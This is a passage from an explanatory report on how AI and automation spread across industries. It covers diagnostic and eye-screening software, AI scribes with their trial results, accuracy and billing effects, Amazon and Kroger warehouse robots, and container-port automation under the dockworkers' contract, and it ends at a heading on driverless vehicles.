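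A tool also has to exchange data with the systems that store images and patient records, or staff must open another program for every scan. The maker of Aeye-DS, another autonomous eye-screening system, has connected it to Epic's hospital records system and claims that the process takes less than a minute from order to result (Retinal Physician's *DR screening integrated into Epic EMR*).

Checking the software also takes time. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares his field with the early years of self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as ordinary cars. He thinks AI in healthcare is closer to where those cars were in 2010 than to where they are now.

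Even fast and trusted software saves time on only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and performing procedures. If s is the share of time spent reading and c the fraction of reading time that AI saves, the number of patients a radiologist can handle rises by a factor of

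1 / (1 − sc)

With s = 0.36 and c = 0.5, capacity rises by 22%. A reader commenting on the Works in Progress article objects that 36% is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study counted time spent on meals, and on teaching and procedures that many radiologists never do. With s = 0.7, the same software would raise capacity by 54%. Caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which is more than the first gain and about half the second, so the forecast for jobs depends heavily on which value of s is right.

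Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Vancouver General Hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Use of imaging among insured Americans rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Better scanners and wider medical uses also contributed to this rise.

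### Microsoft's study of simulated cases

AI systems can now work through a whole diagnosis in addition to reading images. In June 2025, Microsoft announced results for MAI-DxO, a system tested on 304 interactive cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. In each case, the system had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that it was right in up to 85% of cases, compared with 19.9% for a panel of 21 American and British general physicians.

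According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, so the gap probably overstates the system's lead over doctors who can. The journal also tends to publish unusual cases, and scores on those are a poor measure of performance on common complaints.

A score of 85% on hard cases is still good evidence of diagnostic skill, but a simulated case leaves out much of what happens in a clinic. Someone has to examine the patient, notice what the patient doesn't mention, and decide whether a test is worth the wait or the discomfort. The comparison with generalists also leaves out that an unsure general physician can send the patient to a specialist. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct, not whether patients recovered sooner or how often doctors would follow the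 system's advice. The Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 women and almost five years to answer the equivalent question for one kind of X-ray.

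## AI that writes clinical notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, a task that takes up much of a doctor's day now that records are electronic. Makers of image-reading software need a regulator's permission to sell it, but AI scribes were already in use in thousands of American healthcare facilities when the first large randomised trial of them appeared, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) described scribes as "poised to become one of the fastest technology adoptions in healthcare history".

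### From the conversation to the signed note

The doctor first asks the patient, and anyone else in the room, for permission to record. Consent rules vary between American states, according to National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding*. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's auditors, warns that patients may not always know about the recording. Few patients refuse when asked; in a University of Wisconsin trial, 22 declined, fewer than one in a thousand.

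The doctor then starts an app on a phone. When the University of Chicago tried a scribe in 2024, clinicians used their own phones and took an hour of online training, according to *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*. A draft note appears soon after the recording ends, and the doctor reviews, edits and signs it.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how Abridge, an AI scribe that more than 150 American health systems have installed, turns audio into a clinical note. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model uses it, along with the patient's earlier notes and diagnoses, to write a note with the usual sections. In the company's own tests, the speech recognition got about one word in eight wrong but captured 97% of medical terms.

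Another model compares the draft with the transcript and corrects or deletes claims that the conversation does not support. Abridge reports that this model caught 97% of invented statements in an internal test. The doctor has to notice the rest, and can highlight any part of the note to see the matching passage of the transcript.

### Obstacles that scribes avoid

The FDA generally does not treat a program that only drafts a note for a clinician to check as a medical device, so a vendor can sell and change a scribe without the clearance that image-reading software needs. The exemption is less secure for newer functions. According to ASPE, a research office in the US health department, some scribes also point out possible diagnoses and suggest medication orders.

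Hospitals need almost no new equipment to use AI scribes. Wisconsin's university hospitals subscribed to Abridge, an AI scribe, and connected it to their Epic records, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. The expensive part was the electronic record system, which nearly every American hospital had installed by 2018 with the help of federal money. AI scribes spread quickly partly because hospitals had already made most of the other investments they require.

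A hospital can also start with a few volunteers, because doctors who use an AI scribe produce the same kind of note as doctors who type. AT&T, by contrast, had to change a whole exchange and every customer's telephone at the same time.

The doctor who signs the note remains responsible for it. Most scribe companies' contracts require the physician to approve everything the software writes and broadly disclaim liability, according to Medical Economics (2026). A scribe company therefore avoids the risk that the maker of LumineticsCore, the eye-screening software, had to take on.

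Hospitals can pay for an AI scribe without waiting for an insurer to create a billing code. A health economist interviewed by NIHCM, a health research foundation, put the price at $300 to $500 per user a month. Some hospitals offset this cost by using fewer human scribes. At Wisconsin, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. At the prices above, AI scribes for the 556 clinicians who now have them would cost $2.0 million to $3.3 million a year. A small practice that never employed a scribe can't save money this way, and GAO lists cost and technical support among the reasons that small clinics may go without AI scribes.

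### Why the adoption figures differ

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 American physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered a question about which uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice, 72% named at least one, compared with 38% in 2023. The 2026 question listed 17 uses, more than in 2023, which may explain part of the increase. The survey's summary states that over 80% use AI professionally, double the share in 2023, but that figure (81%) includes the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered.

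The share of physicians using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes was much lower, at 28%, up from 21% in 2024. The share was 30% for a separate item that included progress notes. Some physicians probably ticked both, so the figures cannot be added.

In November 2026 Doximity, an online network for doctors, published a survey in which more than half of physicians said they used AI every day (Vaidya 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Daily use is a stricter measure than the AMA's, but the figure covers any kind of AI, including literature searches. Doctors on an online network may also be unusually comfortable with software.

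The US Census Bureau asks businesses, rather than individuals, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In early autumn 2026, 27.6% of health care firms said yes, compared with 24.6% of all firms.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association, early 2026 | Physicians | Any of 17 uses, or unsure what the practice offers | 81% |
| American Medical Association, early 2026 | Physicians | Any of 17 uses | 72% |
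| American Medical Association, early 2026 | Physicians | Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 28% |
| Doximity, November 2026 | Physicians | Any AI, every day | Over 50% |
| Census Bureau, early autumn 2026 | Health care firms | Any AI in the past two weeks | 27.6% |

Most of the gap between physicians' and firms' AI adoption rates could come from differences in firm size. Suppose an area has one hospital with 400 doctors, who all use AI, and 99 practices with two doctors each, of which 20 use it. Then 21% of the firms use AI, but 74% of the doctors do. The Census figure also includes dentists and nursing homes, which the physician surveys leave out.

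Adoption can be much higher where an employer buys the software for everyone. Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 physicians in a network of six hospitals from May 2024 to November 2025. Within a month of getting access, 56% had written a first note with the AI scribe, and nearly all had done so within fourteen months. Hospitals took far longer, eight years, to go from 10% to 90% adoption of electronic records, but this comparison overstates how quickly scribes spread because the scribe figure covers only the time between a doctor getting access and writing a first note.

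Intensity of use was lower and more uneven. Primary care physicians in the network reached 80 to 100 scribe notes a month, while other physicians reached 20 to 25. Doctors kept the AI's note in 29% of recorded sessions, and in those notes they accepted 80 to 90% of the text unchanged.

### Randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (NEJM AI, 2025) reports a two-month trial that began in November 2024 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Physicians with DAX spent 1.7% less, but the interval ran from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase, so the trial did not show that DAX saved time.

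Nabla saved 23 seconds per note and DAX saved 5, according to eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes with Nabla. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%, and the trial averaged the savings over all visits, including those without a scribe. If all the savings came from visits where physicians used the scribe, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits.

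The University of Wisconsin trial, also published in NEJM AI in 2025, was smaller, but its participants used the software more. Its 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants, received Abridge in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The median clinician used it for 71% of notes.

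After excluding extreme values that their data processing had created, the researchers found that time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside scheduled hours fell by about 11 minutes, but this result was no longer statistically significant without the outliers.

The difference in use could explain much of the gap between the two trials. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), found that each additional 10% of visits with a scribe was associated with half a minute less documentation per scheduled hour. At that rate, going from 30% of visits to 70% would save 16 minutes over eight scheduled hours. But doctors choose when to use the scribe, and those it suits best probably use it most, so pushing reluctant doctors to use it more might save less time.

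Both trials also measured well-being. At UCLA, physicians with either scribe scored about 2.8 points better than the control group on a 40-point range that covers burnout, stress and working conditions. Their task load scores fell by 8 to 10% of the scale. At Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, rose slightly but not significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

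A third trial followed in May 2026. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 160 volunteers at Duke University to one of two products, then had them swap. Satisfaction with their workflow rose by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale with one product and by 2.5 with the other, and the second also saved about three more minutes a day on notes. Neither meaningfully changed after-hours work. Because everyone in the trial had a scribe, it is good evidence on which product is better but weaker evidence on how much either helps.

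### Errors in the notes

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", averaging 2.7 to 2.8 on a five-point frequency scale. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild. At Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.6 for thoroughness. The physicians' reports are more informative, because the grading model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the notes.

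Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that scribe errors can be hard to detect and may lead to lawsuits. A fluent note with one invented symptom looks like a correct one. GAO finds few independent studies of accuracy. It also reports that some products do not store the recording, so nobody can check the note against it later. The hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for 30 days.

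The doctor's review is therefore the main safeguard, and it may weaken with practice. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians accepted more of the text unchanged as they gained experience. They take this to mean that doctors learn to run the conversation in a way that produces better notes. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had stopped reading the notes closely, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

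### Satisfaction and measured time

Surveys and computer logs often differ on how much scribes help. In the UCSF study, 86.5% of physicians who answered a survey thought the scribe reduced their documentation time, but their perceived reductions had no overall relationship with those in the logs. Physicians whose documentation time had not changed still had a 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction, compared with 42.5% for those who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

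Some of the most impressive satisfaction results come from studies with weak designs. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no comparison group. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) describes surveys of pilot users at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Emory in Atlanta. Only 22% of the Boston users answered after 84 days, and 11% of the Atlanta users after 60 days. People who had stopped using the software had little reason to reply. The Wisconsin trial deserves more weight because its participants completed 99.7% of their surveys.

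*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) is the largest study of measured clinician time. It compared 1,809 clinicians who had received an AI scribe with 6,772 who had not, at five academic health systems, before and after the scribes were introduced. Those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, about 10% less, and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. In the raw averages, about half of the difference came from an increase in documentation time among clinicians without a scribe.

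Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and those who did saved 27 minutes. But several vendors could not supply usage data, and among clinicians whose usage was known, 43% used it that often.

A saving of 10% is far below what simulations suggested. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, an AI scribe cut documentation time by 69% in simulated primary care visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a human scribe programme in two emergency departments that also saved more, cutting documentation time by 36%.

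Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the JAMA study, thinks the time savings of a quarter of an hour are too small to account fully for the drop in burnout (quoted in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*). Doctors with a scribe also no longer have to remember the conversation or type during it. Clinicians whom the Wisconsin researchers interviewed described less stress and more attention to the patient. Expectations probably contribute too, since doctors know whether they have a scribe. Lower exhaustion is still a benefit, and hospitals that want to keep their doctors may pay for it, but it does not create time for more patients.

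### Billing and costs

American doctors bill an office visit at one of five levels, and higher levels pay more. An AI scribe that records every problem the patient mentions can justify a higher level for the same visit. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* suggests that billing one level higher might add $10 to $40 per visit. At that rate, a scribe that costs $400 a month would pay for itself by raising 10 to 40 visits a month by one level. Clinicians in the JAMA study saw about 120 patients a month before they adopted a scribe.

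The measured effects on revenue vary widely. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated a gain of $167 per clinician a month at Medicare's rates. UCSF found 0.8 more visits and 1.81 more billing units per physician a week, with no rise in denied claims. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* converts that gain to $3,044 a year, or about $254 a month. Neither amount covers a price of $300 a month. One health system reported $1,004 more per provider a month, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), an article on a Peterson Health Technology Institute report.

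Aslim and colleagues found a larger effect, about 35 more billing units per physician a month. They describe this as roughly 20%, although it is only 15% of the earlier average they report, 226.8. The changes they found in visits do not fully explain the increase. Physicians had up to six more visits a month, and about three more at the higher billing levels. In their examples, a short visit earns 1.30 units and a long, complex one earns 2.80. Six more long visits would therefore add about 17 units, and turning three short visits into long ones would add another 4.5. The other 13 or 14 units must come from elsewhere, such as procedures. UCSF's estimate of about 8 units a month fits the change in visits better.

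Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher levels reflect care that doctors gave and had previously underbilled. That may be right, but their billing data don't record how sick the patients were. Trilliant Health makes the same argument about six health systems that adopted scribes, where the share of established patients' visits billed at high levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. Its analysis had no comparison group, and the period includes a 2021 change in the billing rules and several years before most scribes arrived. Nationally, the share of physician office visits billed at the second-highest level rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

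Insurers blame AI more directly. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies insure over 100 million people, estimated that AI in hospital documentation and billing added nearly $1 billion to payments in 2024–2025 (TechRadar, *Hospital AI use is causing medical bills to soar*). Its main evidence is that diagnoses increased while treatment did not. The American Hospital Association replies that hospitals are treating older and sicker patients (*Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the companies that sell the tools blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). All of them have money at stake. Sicker patients alone can't easily explain more diagnoses without more treatment, but the estimated increase is less than $10 per member.

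The extra revenue a hospital earns by using an AI scribe comes from insurers. With electronic records, hospitals paid for the systems while the savings often went to insurers. This difference helps explain why hospitals bought scribes without a subsidy, but the gain is fragile because insurers bear the cost. Axios reported in April 2026 that some insurers were already reducing payments or questioning billing practices, even though good data for 2025 did not yet exist.

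### From writing notes to making decisions

Some AI that informs medical decisions is spreading as quickly as scribes. In the American Medical Association's survey, the share of physicians who use AI to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026, while the share who use it to assist with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. Research summaries have most of the advantages of scribes, since they need no new equipment and doctors decide what to do with them. Scribe companies can also add suggested diagnoses to a program that doctors already have open. Doctors would then not need a separate tool, a requirement that slowed the adoption of image-reading software.

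AI that decides or treats without a doctor would lose most of these advantages. It needs FDA authorisation, someone other than the doctor has to accept liability, and a hospital may need a new billing code because there is no doctor's visit to charge for. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey put clear liability rules for errors among their top priorities for regulators. Mistakes are also harder to catch, because checking a diagnosis may take as much work as making one, while a doctor who was in the room can recognise a wrong sentence in a note. Autonomous eye screening faced these conditions from 2018, and its use had hardly grown by 2023.

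The rapid spread of AI scribes is a reasonable guide to other software that drafts or advises while a clinician stays responsible, but a poor guide to software that acts alone. Even for software that drafts or advises, it is a better guide to adoption than to time saved.

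## Robots in warehouses and container ports

A warehouse robot needs a suitable floor, software that tracks where every item is, and enough orders to keep it busy. Automated port cranes have similar requirements. An AI scribe, by contrast, needs little from a hospital beyond a phone and a link to the patient record. Neither warehouse robots nor automated cranes are new, and one terminal in Rotterdam began automating in the early 1990s. Their spread now depends mostly on where they are profitable.

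### Bringing the shelves to the worker

In a conventional warehouse, a worker with a list spends much of the shift walking between shelves. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose robots eliminated this walking, according to The Robot Report.

When a customer orders a toothbrush, software chooses a movable shelf unit, or pod, that holds one. A flat robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker at a fixed station. The worker takes out the toothbrush, the robot drives off with the pod, and the next pod arrives. Other workers refill the pods by the reverse process, called stowing. The pods can stand close together because nobody has to walk between them.

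This arrangement needs a building with a smooth floor, a large storage area closed to people, and stations along the edge. An old warehouse with fixed racks and narrow aisles would need rebuilding first. Capital turnover therefore limits how fast such robots can spread, much as it did with unit drive in factories.

Amazon's *One million robots now operating in fulfillment centers* lists several kinds of robot. Hercules and Titan carry pods, and Titan can lift twice as much as Hercules. Sequoia makes storing goods 75% faster. A robotic arm called Robin moves packages from a conveyor belt onto a robot that takes them towards the loading dock.

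By July 2025 Amazon had deployed its millionth robot, thirteen years after it bought Kiva, an average of about 77,000 a year. It employed 1.56 million people at the end of 2024, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), and about 1.2 million of its staff work in warehouses, according to GeekWire. That is about five robots for every six warehouse workers. This ratio is a poor measure of how much of the work robots do, because it counts a unit that only carries shelves the same as an arm that sorts packages.

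Software can also make robots already in use more productive. GeekWire reports that DeepFleet, Amazon's AI model for directing robot traffic, improves travel efficiency by 10%. If travel is what limits the fleet, Amazon gets the equivalent of about 100,000 extra robots without rebuilding anything.

### Picking by hand and by Vulcan

Workers still take most items out of pods by hand. A pod holds mixed goods in small compartments, and a person can push a book aside to reach a toothbrush far more easily than a machine can. Amazon's Vulcan robot can now do some of this work. Nusca (2025), in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, describes it as having an arm with a camera and a suction cup, and Amazon calls it its first robot with a sense of touch.

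Vulcan picks and stows items in the highest and lowest rows of a pod, where a person would have to stretch or stoop. This is easier on workers' backs, but a station with a Vulcan still needs a person to handle the middle rows and any items that fall, jam or arrive damaged.

Even Amazon has newer machines in only some of its buildings. It has installed more than 120 machines that make packages to fit each order in more than 20 American fulfilment centres, but it has over 300 facilities worldwide.

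### The plan to hire fewer people

In October 2025 The New York Times described internal Amazon documents about the company's automation plans. According to The Verge Today's *Amazon robotics automation replace 600000 human jobs*, Amazon's robotics team was working towards automating 75% of operations, and the company hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033 while selling about twice as many products. It expected to have avoided 160,000 hires by 2027. Automation would save about 30 cents on each item and $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027.

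If the number of avoided jobs grows steadily from zero to 160,000 over those three years, it averages 80,000, for a total of 240,000 years of work. The forecast saving is then $52,500 per year of work, or about $25 an hour for a full-time job, so most of the saving could be wages that Amazon doesn't pay.

Amazon has almost 1.2 million American employees, so hiring 600,000 more would bring it to 1.8 million. Avoiding those hires leaves the workforce a third smaller than it would have been. That reduction is much smaller than the 75% automation figure, possibly because a step in the process can count as automated while people still supervise it and handle problems.

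According to Prosper Show's *NY Times Reveals Amazon Automation Plans* (2025), executives had presented these hopes to the board the year before. If the workforce stayed flat while sales doubled between 2024 and 2033, items sold per employee would grow by 8% a year. Output per hour in American factories grew by 5.6% a year during the great surge of the 1920s. The comparison is loose, because a single company can move work to contractors who do not appear in its headcount.

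Amazon responded in an interview with Fortune (2025) that even a heavily automated warehouse "could have a thousand [employees] or more". It argued that more robots would mean more orders and so more errors for people to sort out, as well as better-paid jobs repairing the machines. This may well be true of a single building without contradicting the documents, which concern how many people the whole company will need. If each building handles more orders with the same staff, Amazon needs fewer buildings and fewer new workers for the same growth.

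The documents record what executives hoped to achieve, and goals like these are often met late. They are still better evidence than a press release because Amazon did not write them for the public.

### Kroger closes three of eight

Kroger, an American supermarket chain, scaled back its plans for robotic warehouses. In 2018 it began working with Ocado, a British company that designs such warehouses for online grocery orders, and aimed to build 20 of them, according to RetailWire. In November 2025, when it had eight, it announced that it would close three the following January, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Kroger (2025) expected a charge of about $2.6 billion because of the closures and because its automated network was "not meeting financial expectations".

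Kroger paused the project in September 2023 to see whether the first sites would meet their targets, Grocery Dive reports, but it was still planning to expand less than a year before the closures. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, blames the locations. The warehouses were outside cities, too few people ordered from them, and vans had to drive a long way. American shoppers had also come to prefer very fast delivery, which Kroger can offer more cheaply from its roughly 2,700 shops, using couriers from companies such as Instacart.

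Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, blamed the American closures on a lack of volume and denied any fault in the technology, according to ZDNet Korea's *크로거·소베이스 이탈에…오카도, 1000명 감원*. He has an interest in this explanation, but other evidence supports it. Kroger's Detroit warehouse, which also uses Ocado's technology, handled 50% more than its design capacity, and Kroger ordered an extension (UK Investor Magazine's *Ocado delivers strong growth as technology solutions powers EBITDA surge*).

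### What half-empty machines cost

Most of the cost of an automated warehouse is fixed, which means that it stays the same however many orders arrive. If F is the fixed cost per year, v the further cost of each order and Q the number of orders, an order costs

c = v + F/Q

In an invented example, a site costs $50 million a year for equipment, building and upkeep, can handle up to 5 million orders a year, and spends another $6 on each order. Staff in an ordinary shop can pick and pack the same order for $18.

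| Orders a year | Share of capacity | Fixed cost per order | Total cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 100% | $10 | $16 |
| 4.17 million | 83% | $12 | $18 |
| 2.5 million | 50% | $20 | $26 |

At full volume, the robots cost $2 less per order than the shop, but at half volume they cost $8 more. The costs are equal at F/(18 − v), or 4.17 million orders, so a shortfall of only 17% eliminates the robots' advantage. A drop in orders hurts the shop much less, because it can give its pickers fewer hours.

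Companies also have to estimate order volume well before a warehouse opens. Tom Andersson, a warehouse analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*, compares an automated warehouse to a factory that needs a minimum throughput, and says planning can take three years. Kroger was partly planning for a boom in online groceries that faded after the pandemic.

Results must be much worse to justify closing a site than to justify not building it. If $30 million of the $50 million yearly cost is for equipment that has no other use, closing saves only the other $20 million. At half volume, the costs Kroger could avoid by closing would be $8 + $6 = $14 an order, still less than the shop's $18, so it should keep the robots running. On these figures, it should close the site only below about 1.67 million orders a year, a third of capacity. Kroger closed its three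 sites even though it also had to pay Ocado a reported $350 million (Chain Store Age). Orders were therefore probably far below plan, or running the sites and delivering from them was unusually expensive.

Fenyo's point about location can't fully explain such failures. GIANT, another American grocer, opened an automated site within Philadelphia in 2021, with nearly 70 robots and capacity for up to 15,000 orders a week. It too is shutting down, according to Warehouse Automation's *Why GIANT Is Shutting Down Its AutoStore E-Commerce Hub*. Even in a dense city, an automated warehouse needs many of the people within reach to order from it.

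Results since then have been mixed. Volumes at Ocado's remaining warehouses outside Britain grew by 27% in the year to mid-2026, according to Quartr's *Ocado Group (OCDO) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). But Quilter Cheviot (2026), an investment firm, notes that Kroger has postponed a planned site in Phoenix by two years. In Canada, the grocer Sobeys has decided to close an Ocado warehouse. Reuters' *UK's Ocado to cut 1,000 jobs* (2026) reports doubts about whether the model suits companies whose customers live outside dense cities.

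### One company's curve and a whole industry's

Amazon's million robots are a poor guide to adoption across the industry. If one company owned 300 of a country's 10,000 warehouses and put robots in all of them while nobody else bought any, adoption would be complete within that company but only 3% across the industry. The share would look larger if counted by parcels, just as AI use in health care looks larger when counted by doctors than by firms.

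Amazon also has cost advantages over other owners. It makes its own mobile robots, so it pays no supplier's margin, and it can spread the cost of software such as DeepFleet over more than 300 facilities. A program that cost $300 million to develop would cost Amazon about $1 million a building, while a company with three buildings would pay $100 million for each. Smaller firms can buy or rent from a supplier instead, but then they depend on that supplier's terms, as Kroger did.

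Employment is also a poor guide to how fast robots are spreading. The Irish Times notes that Walmart, which has invested in supply-chain automation, added more than $150 billion to its yearly revenue over five years while its headcount fell slightly. Part of the extra revenue came from the substantial rise in prices over those years, and the figures don't separate the effect of robots from that of better scheduling or self-checkout.

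### Cranes and vehicles in a container port

At a port, a crane on the quay lifts a container off the ship, a vehicle takes it to the storage yard, and another crane stacks it there. The yard crane later loads it onto a truck or train. Trucks leave through a gate, where someone checks their papers. Terminal operators can automate each step separately.

Cameras and radio tags can read truck and container numbers at the gate. Automated gantry cranes, which straddle the yard's stacks on rails, can place containers without a driver on board, and automated guided vehicles can replace the drivers who move containers between quay and yard. Semi-automated machines still need a person, often at a screen in an office, for the last few inches of a movement. CBS News names only three fully automated terminals in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

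*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones. All twenty had automated some paperwork, for instance at the gates. Nine of the foreign ports had automated cranes or vehicles, but only four of the American ones did. A port counted if at least one of its terminals had the equipment, so these figures show little about how extensively each port used it. Only two of Long Beach's five terminals used four or more of the technologies GAO looked for.

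The gap in automation between American and foreign ports has several causes. One industry source told GAO that automated equipment needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot equivalent units a year to pay for itself, and most American ports handle less. GAO chose its foreign ports from the largest in the world, which explains part of the gap. Many foreign ports also move containers from one ship to another, which is simpler to automate than loading trucks that arrive at all hours. Some European ports are also short of workers.

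Ports face the same fixed-cost problem as Kroger, but over a longer period. Several American operators estimated that automated cranes and vehicles take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for themselves, by which time they are near the end of their working lives. A crane that lasts 20 years and takes 20 years to recover its cost makes no profit, and it loses money if trade dips.

Access to undeveloped land also matters. One operator told GAO that it would not have automated without an undeveloped site next to its terminal, because rebuilding the existing terminal would have cost too much. Another spent ten years converting its existing terminals and had to shut them for part of that time.

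### Are automated terminals faster?

GAO found too little research and data on the effects of port automation to draw broad conclusions, so it relied on interviews with 34 ports, operators, unions and suppliers.

Most of them thought that automation could raise a terminal's capacity, largely because automated cranes can stack containers more closely. But two operators, one American and one foreign, reported that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years. Rain and fog can interfere with its sensors, it breaks down more often, and it handles unexpected situations poorly. One terminal tried operating its yard cranes remotely, found this slower, and went back to having drivers in the cabs.

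The operator that spent ten years rebuilding did better. It told GAO that its capacity had doubled and its terminal had become the most productive in the country, although its labour costs rose, partly because it was handling more. The company had spent too much on the project to be a neutral judge, but it is unlikely to have imagined a doubling of capacity. The most likely explanation is that automation helps a port that is short of space and has plenty of cargo, and often slows down one that has room to spare.

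A faster terminal may also just move delays elsewhere. S&P Global quotes a warning in the GAO review that gains at a port "will be lost further down the chain" unless trucking and warehouses speed up too. Telephone exchanges had the same difficulty, because switching calls was only one of many connected tasks.

### The dockworkers' contract to 2030

On the US East and Gulf Coasts, a labour contract also limits what operators can install. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike for three days in October 2024 and suspended the strike when employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. The ILA and the employers' association, USMX, reached an agreement on automation in January 2025. Their *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030.

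It bans remotely operated quay cranes, as well as fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It allows yard cranes, including remotely controlled ones, but each new one needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

Before an operator buys any other new technology that affects jobs, it must negotiate staffing with the local union, and the two sides have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, after which it goes to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearings. A dispute can therefore last seven months plus the hearings, but the union can't block a permitted machine indefinitely. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the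 union may stop work.

In the threshold model, the contract's higher pay makes automation more attractive, but its staffing rule limits the hours a machine can save. If one person at a screen could look after four yard cranes, a terminal with 20 cranes would need 5 operators per shift, but the contract requires 20.

The union's president, Harold Daggett, has called automation "a major threat" to dockworkers' jobs and their future. Another union told GAO that terminals automate to spend less on labour and shift the profit to their owners. The best-known estimate of job losses comes from a 2022 study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union. It found that two automated terminals in California had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 650 (SupplyChainBrain).

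Port operators answer that they need more capacity on land they cannot extend, and that automation makes a dangerous workplace safer. One terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated yard cranes and none in the months afterwards. Operators also argue that a port with more cargo needs more workers. The operator that built on new land reported hundreds of new jobs, although its equipment needed fewer people per container. Each side can find a port that supports its case, because growth or decline in trade at the time may affect employment more than the machines do, as the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* cautions.

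It is hard to tell how much the contract slows automation. The West Coast is the natural comparison, because its dockworkers accepted automation in earlier agreements and the country's three fully automated terminals are all there. But most West Coast terminals still use conventional equipment, so permission alone has not led to rapid change. Most eastern ports are probably too small for full automation to pay, whatever the contract allows. The ban matters more at the few large ones, such as New York and New Jersey, and its effect may outlast 2030, because an operator that needs 10 to 20 years to recover the cost of a crane has to guess what the next contract will allow.

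## Driverless taxis and trucks

A driverless car shares public roads with cyclists, roadworks and police officers and needs a state's permission to be there, whereas an automated port crane works on fenced land that its owner controls. Vehicles first drove themselves over long distances in 2005, but the public could not order a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

### From the desert races to Phoenix

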